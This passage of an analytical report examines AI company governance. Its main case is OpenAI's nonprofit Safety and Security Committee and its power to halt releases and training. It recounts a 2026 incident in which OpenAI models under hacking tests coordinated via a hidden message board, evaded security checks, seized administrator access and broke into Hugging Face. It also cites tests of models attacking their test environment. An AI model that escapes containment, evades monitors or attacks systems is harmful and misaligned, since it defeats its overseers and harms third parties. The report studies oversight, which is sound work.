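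At those values, xAI's investors received a fifth of the combined company. If xAI was worth only $150 billion, their fifth of a $1.15 trillion company would be worth $230 billion, and the extra $80 billion would have come from SpaceX's existing investors. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reported that SOC Investment Group, an adviser to union pension funds, questioned whether staff departures had reduced the value of xAI's assets. SOC owned no SpaceX stock and had already warned investors against buying it. The D&O Diary's *The SpaceX xAI Merger* (2026) suggested that private companies could merge with less friction, but that scrutiny might follow when SpaceX sold shares to the public.

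The merger turned Tesla's right to buy xAI stock into a right to buy SpaceX stock. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the government had cleared the purchase, which Tesla completed on 12 March. The clearance was part of an antitrust process, which examines competition and not whether a deal is fair to Tesla's stockholders. SpaceX was worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading in June, so Tesla probably had a large gain on paper, though its directors could not have counted on that in January.

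SpaceX's outside investors have even less power over Musk than Tesla's. Occhino reports that he owns about 45% of SpaceX but controls roughly 82% of the votes. Only holders of its high-vote shares can remove him, and stockholders must take claims to arbitration. Three large public pension investors called this "the most management-favorable governance structure ever brought to the U.S. markets" at that scale. If Musk now moves chips between xAI and SpaceX's other projects, they stay within one company, and outsiders have little chance of reversing the decision.

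Tesla could soon join the same group. In October 2026 Musk said that independent directors at Tesla and SpaceX had formed special committees to consider a combination, and that he could not take part because he was a "conflicted party." The chip swap should have gone through the same procedure. Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger* reported that he had publicly called a merger a "good idea" that week, despite his conflict.

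*Tesla (TSLA) proxy shows a board getting ready for a SpaceX merger* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the chair of Tesla's pay committee also sits on SpaceX's board and that Musk's stock awards would pay out quickly after a merger. Both are further reasons to watch the committees closely. The merger terms remained unsettled when Tesla's stockholders met on 3 December. EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026) reported that any deal would need the support of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares. Unlike the vote on xAI, that vote could stop the deal. A merger would end the companies' competition for chips, but it could leave Tesla's stockholders in a company where Musk has most of the votes.

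### Meta and the case for founder control

Mark Zuckerberg already holds 60.6% of the votes at Meta, according to *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026), so he can choose the directors who review the company's spending on AI. Other founders, including Anthropic's, also have special voting shares, but Zuckerberg has enough votes to decide ordinary board elections alone.

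In October 2026 Meta announced a new class of non-voting stock. *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026) explained that Meta could use it to raise cash, buy companies or recruit AI researchers without reducing Zuckerberg's control. Stockholders sued, arguing that he was "fixated with his control." *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) noted that he could also sell his non-voting shares to pay a wealth tax.

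The plaintiffs say an independent committee failed to review the plan properly. Meta says the new shares would benefit stockholders and give it more flexibility as AI drives its business. It paused the plan during the lawsuit, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *Meta因股东诉讼暂缓发行无投票权C类股 原计划集资975亿美元* (2026). A Delaware court will hold a trial in April 2027, according to Scott's *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta (NASDAQ* (2026). Meta's investors have therefore delayed a decision by a chief executive they cannot outvote, while Tesla's xAI plaintiffs are still arguing about which court should hear their case.

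Speed is a weak defence of Tesla's chip swap, although defenders of founder control say that it lets a company act quickly, as well as invest for years without giving in to investors who want profits sooner. If a committee had taken two days to approve the swap, and all 12,000 chips had sat idle meanwhile, the lost chip time would have been worth about $1.2 million at $2 per chip-hour, or about 0.2% of the chips' value. If the chips really would have sat in a warehouse without the swap, independent directors would have had a good reason to agree to it, perhaps for a fee.

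Freedom from short-term pressure does not justify the swap either. Tesla's own AI work was a long-term investment, and Musk delayed its chips to help a company in which most Tesla stockholders had no stake. The argument fits Meta's AI spending better, because the stockholders who pay for the chips also own whatever Meta builds with them. They might benefit if Zuckerberg can ignore a few bad quarters. But if the spending proves a mistake, Meta's directors can overrule him only if he doesn't remove them first.

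## The powers OpenAI's nonprofit kept in the 2025 restructuring

Unlike Zuckerberg, Altman cannot choose the directors who supervise him, because a nonprofit appoints every director of the company he runs. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept several legal powers over it. The most useful powers in an emergency belong to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board that can halt a model's release.

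OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, would have left the nonprofit with much less power. The PBC would have run the business while the nonprofit pursued charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, pressed the company to reconsider. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI then agreed to keep the PBC under the nonprofit. It signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) on 27 October 2025. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection the next day, on nearly the same conditions.

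### The committee's move away from management

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, soon after the company disbanded its Superalignment team. The committee initially had nine members (OpenAI, 2024). Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other directors were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. The remaining five were senior employees, including the heads of preparedness, alignment science and security. Counting Altman, six of the nine worked for the company whose safety they were reviewing. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards over 90 days. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June.

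Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, who directs Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, became its chair. On 15 September the nonprofit's directors adopted a unanimous written consent setting out the SSC's authority. Altman was one of those directors, so he must have agreed to it. OpenAI has not published the consent, although the 2025 agreements rely on it.

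By November 2025 the SSC had four members, none of them OpenAI employees. Kolter thought the agreements with the attorneys general largely confirmed powers the committee already had, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel may have one of the most important jobs in technology* (O'Brien, 2025). But the agreements made those powers harder to take away, because OpenAI had promised two state governments that it would keep them.

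### What the agreements provide

#### Choosing and removing directors

OpenAI's Class N stock gives the nonprofit the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, and the nonprofit's board can also remove them. (Anthropic uses the same name for ordinary non-voting shares, and its trust elects directors through a different class.)

Other stockholders can remove directors too. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by a group of lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, the PBC's charter allows removal by a two-thirds vote of the stockholders. They can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, which would be three of the nine directors in office in late 2026. The nonprofit held about 26% of the common stock at the time of the restructuring. If every share has one vote, removing a director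 over the nonprofit's opposition would have required about 90% of the remaining votes.

The nonprofit would also choose the replacements, so investors could not appoint their own directors. But investors might still be able to punish a director who cost them money for the sake of the mission.

Under paragraph 7 of the California memorandum, the PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval before it changes its mission or governance guidelines, sells itself or its material assets, issues more Class N stock, creates most kinds of stock that can vote for directors, or amends its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the nonprofit's rights. These consent rights protect the nonprofit's control of the company, but none covers moving chips or staff from one team to another. The consent rights of MPower's lenders have the same gap.

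#### The mission-only rule

Paragraph 8 of the memorandum replaces the usual balancing duty of a PBC's directors with a stricter rule for "safety and security issues". OpenAI's PBC directors may consider only the mission on these issues, not stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI put the rule in the PBC's charter, as section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law allows.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, a review of the agreement's first year, criticizes OpenAI for dropping explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. The change matters less than it might seem, because the memorandum ties the PBC's mission to the wording in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Jennings's office understood that mission to include developing and distributing AGI safely.

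#### The SSC and its chair

The SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit. Its mandate, which the memorandum quotes from the 2024 consent, covers "safety and security processes and practices" in model development and deployment. Paragraph 9 requires a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, consistent with its practice before the restructuring. Under paragraph 11, the SSC can require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems," even if a model falls within the company's own risk limits.

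This is reversal power, held by a body that the PBC's executives cannot dismiss. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had authority over the whole company but no standing procedure for blocking a single release while leaving him in his job.

The SSC's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and cannot sit on the PBC's. Kolter, the chair, can attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees as a non-voting observer. He also receives the information that PBC directors regularly get, and anything else they receive about AI safety and security. These rights protect him if the directors try to exclude him, but they help much less if executives withhold information from the directors, as the old board said Altman had done.

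#### Notice to the attorneys general

The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a material reduction in its Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to examine these proposals. The nonprofit must also give advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority, but the memorandum does not specify how many days.

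Neither state has a veto, but either could go to court. Their power over the PBC comes mainly through the nonprofit, because an attorney general can sue charity directors who neglect their duties. In principle, an attorney general could sue SSC members who neglect those duties by allowing a dangerous release for commercial reasons. Disputes over the memorandum go to a state court in San Francisco.

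The notice requirement protects the structure over months but is of little use during an emergency. OpenAI does not have to tell California before it releases a risky model, or when executives and the SSC disagree about one. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's mission and strategy committee must be available twice a year. An official who relied on the quarterly meetings could learn of a decision up to three months late.

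### Three emergencies

The agreements give the SSC very different degrees of control over a release, a training run and a transfer of compute.

| Emergency | Wording that applies | Can the SSC block it? | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model is ready for release | Power to halt "the release of models or AI systems" | Yes | Whether executives inform the SSC in time |
| An internal training run should stop | Oversight of "model development"; power to require "mitigation measures" | Probably | Whether those measures include stopping a run |
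| Executives move compute from safety work to a product | Oversight of "safety and security processes and practices" | Doubtful, unless the move affects a release | Whether a budget decision is a safety issue |

#### A dangerous model ready for release

Suppose tests show that a finished model could help people make biological weapons, but executives want to release it because a rival has just launched a better product. Under paragraph 11, the SSC can block the release even if the model passed the company's own thresholds. The mission-only rule also prevents the PBC's directors from citing lost sales as a reason to release it.

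If executives released the model anyway, the nonprofit could presumably sue under its contract with the PBC, or it could replace the PBC's directors, but either step would take longer than the release. OpenAI could not recall published weights. It could later withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, and an order to do so would probably count as a "mitigation measure". To stop a release in practice, the SSC needs to know about the model beforehand, and OpenAI's engineers have to treat the SSC's refusal as final.

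#### An internal training run that should stop

If a model still in training began breaking out of its test environment, as OpenAI's models did before they attacked Hugging Face in 2026, the SSC would have a good argument that it could stop the run. Its mandate mentions development as well as deployment, and its power to require mitigation measures is not limited to releases. A model escaping its controls is also clearly a safety issue.

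OpenAI's executives could answer that the mandate covers "processes and practices" and not individual training runs. They could add that "up to and including" makes halting a release the strongest measure available, and that stopping a run is more drastic. The contract also follows the SSC's practice before October 2025, so if the SSC had never stopped a training run by then, the executives might argue that it had no such right to preserve.

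The committee's reading seems legally stronger than the executives', and it is also more sensible. A mistaken stop would do limited harm because OpenAI would lose a few days of chip time and could then resume the run.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to stop developing a model further once it reaches "critical" abilities in areas such as cybersecurity. But Not For Private Gain (2026) found no such commitment in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules. California can fine OpenAI for breaking the Frontier Governance Framework. If it cannot also fine the company for breaking the Preparedness Framework, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may be the only outside check on a decision to continue training such a model.

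#### Compute moved from safety work to a product

In the last case, Altman or Brockman moves most of the safety researchers' chips to ChatGPT for eight weeks. If the researchers were using those chips to test a model due for release, the SSC could refuse to approve the model until they finished testing. Executives would then have to return the chips or accept a delay.

If the chips were taken from long-term research, no release would depend on them, and the SSC would have much less power over the decision. Executives made this kind of decision in 2023 and 2024, when they refused chips to the Superalignment team. The committee could argue that a company's safety practices include how much computing it devotes to safety. Executives could reply that every budget decision affects safety a little, and that the SSC would end up running the company if it had to approve them all.

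The legal standard that the PBC's directors must follow also depends on whether they treat the transfer as a "safety and security" issue. If they do, they may consider only the mission. Otherwise, it is a commercial decision in which they must take stockholders' interests into account, and courts will rarely question the result. Because "safety and security" is undefined, the directors have some freedom to choose the standard by how they classify the transfer.

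Paragraph 8 applies the mission-only rule to "all actions and decisions" that SSC members make in that role. A broad reading would make anything the committee decided a safety issue, so the committee could enlarge its own authority just by using it. A court would probably look first at the unpublished 2024 consent and the contract. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to release the relevant wording.

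The nonprofit's full board may have a better claim to resources than the SSC does. Under paragraph 13, the PBC must supply the nonprofit, free of charge, with the staff, research, AI models and other support it reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The board could not use this clause to return chips to a team inside the PBC, but it might be able to demand compute for the nonprofit's own safety research. There is no sign that it has tried. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and said it was not a research organisation.

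### Kolter's testimony

In November 2025 Kolter told O'Brien that the SSC could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met," but he would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential. On 12 May 2026 he testified that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, according to the trial transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He said that on many other occasions the committee had also delayed a release by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

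This is the best public evidence that the committee does more than approve what executives bring to it. Kolter had an interest in presenting his committee as effective, but he gave a specific number in sworn testimony that OpenAI's records could contradict. Even the critics at Not For Private Gain called it encouraging.

The delays caused by questions may matter more than the two formal requests. The Market Basket directors could ask their chief executive for a budget and wait months without getting it. When the SSC asks for test results before approving a model, the company cannot release it until someone produces them, so the approval right gives executives a reason to answer quickly.

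The dates, models and reasons for the two requests are not public, so it is impossible to tell whether they involved serious dangers or paperwork. It is also unclear how long the delays lasted. The absence of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked them to give up much. Kolter spoke of requesting delays, whereas the memorandum gives the SSC authority to require them, and this difference will become visible only when executives want to refuse.

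The SSC is hard to judge from outside, as a cancelled release shows. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar," the company said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jackson (2026) reported in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than its predecessors. He described the decision as seemingly OpenAI's own, which leaves open whether the SSC asked for it, agreed to it or only heard about it.

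### Overlapping boards and missing staff

When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have a second such director. OpenAI did so seven weeks early, when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who had joined in July, serve on both boards. By the autumn, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors were also directors of the PBC.

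The overlap between the two boards makes the power to replace the PBC's directors much weaker than it looks. If all 11 nonprofit directors vote, a removal needs six votes, and only Kolter and Christiano do not have a seat on the PBC's board. At least four directors who sit on both boards would therefore have to vote to remove a colleague or themselves. Not For Private Gain warned that if most of the directors were loyal mainly to the PBC, the nonprofit's control would be "effectively meaningless."

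The vote count is somewhat better on the Safety and Security Committee, which has five members if nobody left when Christiano joined. He and Kolter would then need only one more vote for a majority. The mission-only rule should also reduce the conflict, because directors have to apply the same standard to a safety issue on either board. The overlap causes the most harm earlier, when somebody must decide whether to treat a decision as a safety issue.

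Many of the directors also have business reasons to want OpenAI to grow. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors in office before Christiano joined as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot service Poe is a major OpenAI customer. Vélez leads Nubank and Vince leads BNY, both financial companies that buy from OpenAI. These ties don't prove that any director made a bad decision, but the memorandum lets the PBC's board judge its own members' independence, so directors with such ties help decide whether they count as independent.

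The nonprofit itself has a financial interest in the PBC's value growing quickly. Besides its shares, it holds a right to receive more if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this could bias the SSC's decisions about releases. The SSC's members do not receive the money personally, so this seems less worrying than their own companies' dealings with OpenAI.

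Lack of staff is probably the more serious weakness. The SSC's members are part-time directors overseeing thousands of employees. Kolter confirmed at the trial that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. The hires OpenAI announced in March 2026 work on grants and general operations, and by September Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence of anyone employed to help oversee the PBC. The nonprofit also had no chief executive.

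Paragraph 13 of the memorandum promises the nonprofit reasonable support in general but does not mention the SSC, so the *OpenAI Report Card* overstates it by treating proper staffing of the committee as a requirement. But the paragraph also lets the nonprofit's board decide what support it needs and make the PBC pay for it, which weakens any excuse for a staff shortage.

OpenAI's position, as far as its directors have explained it, is that safety work belongs in the PBC. Taylor testified that the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety." On this view, the SSC can question the company's experts and does not need its own. OpenAI also said the SSC would oversee the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

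The division of labour is reasonable for routine reviews. Few outsiders know OpenAI's models as well as the researchers who train them, and a small independent staff might only repeat their tests. But the arrangement works badly when the committee needs to find out what the researchers' managers have missed or would rather not mention. The researchers who would have to tell Kolter about a problem depend on the PBC's executives for their pay, chips and promotion. Even two or three people who reported only to the SSC could read incident logs and speak to engineers between meetings.

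The critics also have a stake in this argument. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, who signed both of Not For Private Gain's reviews, had received a subpoena from OpenAI at his home during its dispute with Musk. He nevertheless viewed Kolter favourably, telling O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff.

The SSC has given outsiders little help in judging its work. In September 2026, Сизов (2026) noted in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, that Kolter had not publicly commented on that year's security incidents. OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety after the incidents. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally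 verifiable behavior and results," but outsiders mostly cannot verify the committee's own behaviour.

### The missing mission report

The memorandum requires the PBC to publish a report "at least annually" on its progress towards the mission. OpenAI had published none by early September 2026, and there was no public sign of one by early December.

The memorandum gives no date for the report, so whether it is late depends on how the year is counted. If the report was due within a year of the restructuring, OpenAI missed the deadline of 28 October 2026 by more than five weeks. If OpenAI owes one report for each full calendar year, it could publish its account of 2026 in early 2027 and claim to have complied.

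It also does not require the report to mention the SSC. OpenAI could fill the report with grants and scientific advances and still satisfy the wording. Not For Private Gain asked for details of when the committee had required safeguards or delays, how it learned of security incidents and what staff and money it had. OpenAI could disclose most of this without revealing anything useful to an attacker. The number of delays, their length in days and the general type of risk would be enough.

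### What a stock listing would change

In June 2026 OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees in August that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner.

Under the California memorandum, the nonprofit keeps its powers as long as it holds its Class N stock, even if the PBC lists its shares. It can lose its sole right to appoint directors only if its own board agrees. Once listed, OpenAI would probably qualify as a controlled company, since one holder chooses the whole board, and could then avoid some stock exchange rules on independence. The memorandum would still require a majority of independent directors.

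The SSC's approval right is easier to change because it rests on a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC, whose boards largely overlap. The two organizations could rewrite the contract before a listing, but they would have to give the California Attorney General advance notice of any material reduction in the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the contract would survive a listing. A listing might make the contract public, because companies selling shares in the United States normally have to file their important agreements.

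New share sales would dilute the nonprofit's ordinary stake but not its power to appoint directors. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the nonprofit's stake fell from 26% to about 22%. Removing a director against its wishes would then take about 86% of the other stockholders' votes, compared with 90% before. Each further sale would make removal a little easier.

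A listing would also make it easier for investors to sue. While OpenAI is private, stockholders need a 2% stake to enforce the balancing duty, worth about $17 billion at its March valuation. After a listing, stock worth $2 million would be enough. If a stockholder sued over a costly delay, the directors' best defence would be that the delay was a safety decision, in which the charter forbade them to consider stockholders' financial interests. That defence would be much stronger if OpenAI had defined "safety and security" before the dispute began.

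## OpenAI's decisions before and after the Hugging Face incident of 2026

By July 2026, the SSC's powers had been in OpenAI's restructuring agreements for almost nine months. That month, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability gained internet access that the company had not authorised and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

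Most of the public evidence about what people at OpenAI decided comes from the company itself. On 26 August it published a technical report on the incident and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Neither names anyone who made a decision. OpenAI admitted several mistakes in them, which makes its account more believable on those points, but it was also under legal pressure. CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general had written that month to demand details, and that Alabama's had issued a subpoena.

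### Warnings from May to July

An internal team noticed the first signs in late May, when it saw an AI agent (a model that carries out a task on its own) using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents. It also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI has not identified the team or explained what it did with this information. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the message board or its significance. Stopping in May would have delayed experimental models that OpenAI never planned to release, so customers would probably not have noticed.

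On Saturday 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and found the message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. They may have thought that hacking attempts by the models were expected in a hacking test, but OpenAI has not given their reasons.

The decision to continue the run is the hardest to defend of those made before the break-in, because the responders had correctly identified the cause. Stopping would have wasted some chip time and caused a delay, neither of which OpenAI has quantified. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that experts consulted by Fortune estimated the later investigation's computing alone cost $4 million to $15 million. If stopping the run had cost $100,000, it would have been worthwhile with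 at least a 2.5% chance of avoiding a $4 million investigation, or a 0.7% chance of avoiding a $15 million one.

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Responders found the next day that an intruder had administrator-level control of it, and they took it offline. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and told the service's developer about a flaw. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI has not disclosed who approved resuming them.

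The repair dealt with the known faults, but there is no sign that anyone asked whether the same models would look for new ones. The models regained unauthorised internet access within about a day, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The evaluations had been suspended for only about two days, so another week of checks would have been a modest delay. The responders seem to have treated the event as a security fault to repair rather than evidence about how the models behaved.

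### Discovery and shutdown

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before anyone at OpenAI had connected it with the company's tests. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's internal systems prompted an investigation, and on 20 July investigators found evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The company informed Hugging Face, began shutting down the evaluation and disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

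OpenAI disclosed the incident promptly once it knew, although secrecy would have been difficult because Hugging Face's investigators had already found the address of an OpenAI server. At a press event on 23 July, Brockman avoided questions about the incident by saying the investigation was continuing, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

OpenAI took longer to stop the models than to decide to stop them. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another saved version that was still running. A board that ordered a model halted would have had the same difficulty, because staff cannot stop copies they do not know about. OpenAI has since begun building a tool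 to find and halt evaluations across the company.

### The pause in training and evaluation

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI announced this pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after the two weeks had ended, and did not give exact dates. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of the announcement, while smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

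OpenAI had a separate problem with Astra, the model it was preparing for release. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which the company published on 7 August, said OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI paused Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

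OpenAI gave reporters different impressions of why it had acted. Forlini quoted the company as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically." But Mia Glaese, a research leader at OpenAI, said that everything it was doing was "intended to prevent something like Hugging Face from happening again," according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*. Both the break-in and Astra's abilities probably contributed. The reason matters because OpenAI had promised in its framework to halt development at the Critical level, whereas its executives could choose whether to pause after a break-in.

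This was the broadest safety-related pause in AI development that OpenAI had disclosed, but the company had disclosed an earlier one. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that on 20 July OpenAI had described pausing an unreleased model after it escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Forlini nevertheless described the later pause as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety.

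OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. If the two-week pause had left 100,000 chips idle at $2 an hour each, the lost chip time would have been worth about $67 million. The real cost may have been much lower, since OpenAI could have used the chips for other work.

OpenAI now runs automated systems that examine what its models do and, where possible, the reasoning they write out before acting. It estimates that this monitoring requires ongoing computing equal to about 20% of that used for the monitored work. Work that uses 1,000 chips would therefore need about 200 more for monitoring. Without extra chips, OpenAI would have to reduce the monitored work by about 17%.

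Under a new rule that accompanies the monitoring, on-call staff must pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would probably have required the staff on duty on 27 June to stop the evaluation, since they had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. That is encouraging, but the company had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the test is weaker evidence of how they would handle a different one.

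### The restart and the release of Astra

OpenAI restarted the large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, two days after telling the public that the run was still on hold. It disclosed the restart on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and said it had first put new safety and security requirements in place. In the same post, OpenAI confirmed that the existing Astra had reached the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It said the model would be available soon, with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted to selected users.

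OpenAI supported this judgement with its own test results. It gave models very difficult hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still complied with about one in 12, although OpenAI had other safeguards to catch some of these.

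OpenAI repeatedly said Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that an internal model from Astra's model family had created an unauthorised administrator credential in OpenAI's systems on 19 July. OpenAI says this was a distinct model and that the later stages of its training differed from Astra's. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the tests of Astra itself more important.

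OpenAI went on to release Astra. It later scrapped the GPT-6.1 update, which suggests that it was still willing to hold back a model after the summer's publicity had faded.

### The two frameworks and California's law

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's strictest published rules, which cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions and demand information, and the board may "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action."

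That clause lets the board reverse some decisions about development as well as releases, because the framework covers both. OpenAI wrote the framework before the restructuring and had not updated it by September 2026, so it does not specify whether "the board" is now the nonprofit's or the PBC's. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the framework was 17 months old by then, although OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year.

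The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity until it has specified adequate safeguards. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all work on Astra on 7 August, because it had never published safeguards for that level. Instead, it paused only the work that did not meet its new requirements.

OpenAI could answer that it had only failed to rule out the Critical level at that point and specified new security controls on the same day. This defence is fair for the first few weeks but weaker for the restart, because by 28 August the company had gathered most of the evidence for its formal announcement four days later. By then its compliance depended on whether controls devised over the summer counted as the safeguards it had promised. Not For Private Gain called them improvised. The framework does not say who must approve such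 safeguards or how long they must be in place, so the company largely judged its own compliance.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, within days of the first warnings, is narrower. It mainly covers models released to the public, but it also applies to some internal models where the risk is that they will evade oversight, which fits what happened in July. It lets OpenAI approve further development when the remaining risk is acceptable, and it does not include the older framework's promise to halt.

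California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose, so breaking the promise to halt in its Preparedness Framework would probably not violate that duty. OpenAI still says that the Preparedness Framework, the older of the two, "remains the foundation" of its approach and goes beyond what the law requires.

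SB 53 might still apply to the older promise, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. If OpenAI told the public that it would halt development while planning not to, California could sue. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a promise that executives made sincerely and later reinterpreted would probably not break it.

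The June decision may be a better basis for a case. OpenAI says in the Frontier Governance Framework that it investigates and escalates potential safety incidents "as appropriate" under an internal plan. In August it admitted that "weaknesses in how we responded to and escalated early warning signs" had contributed to the break-in. That admission would help the state, but the words "as appropriate" would give OpenAI a defence, and the plan is not public.

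California's SB 53 may also have required OpenAI to report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Most reportable incidents under the law involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the public accounts describe none of these. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to produce such deception. The research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had evaded automated security checks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The exception might not apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI.

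If OpenAI had to report the incident and discovered it on 20 July, its deadline was 4 August. If the 27 June alert counted as discovery, the deadline was 12 July, during the attack. Reports are confidential, and OpenAI has not said publicly whether it filed one.

Even a successful lawsuit would cost OpenAI little. Under section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. Legislators had reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. At the annual rate of $20 billion that Friar reported for the end of 2025, OpenAI would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes. A finding that the company broke its own rules would probably matter more than the fine to customers, investors and the officials supervising its restructuring.

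### Christiano's appointment and Altman's promise

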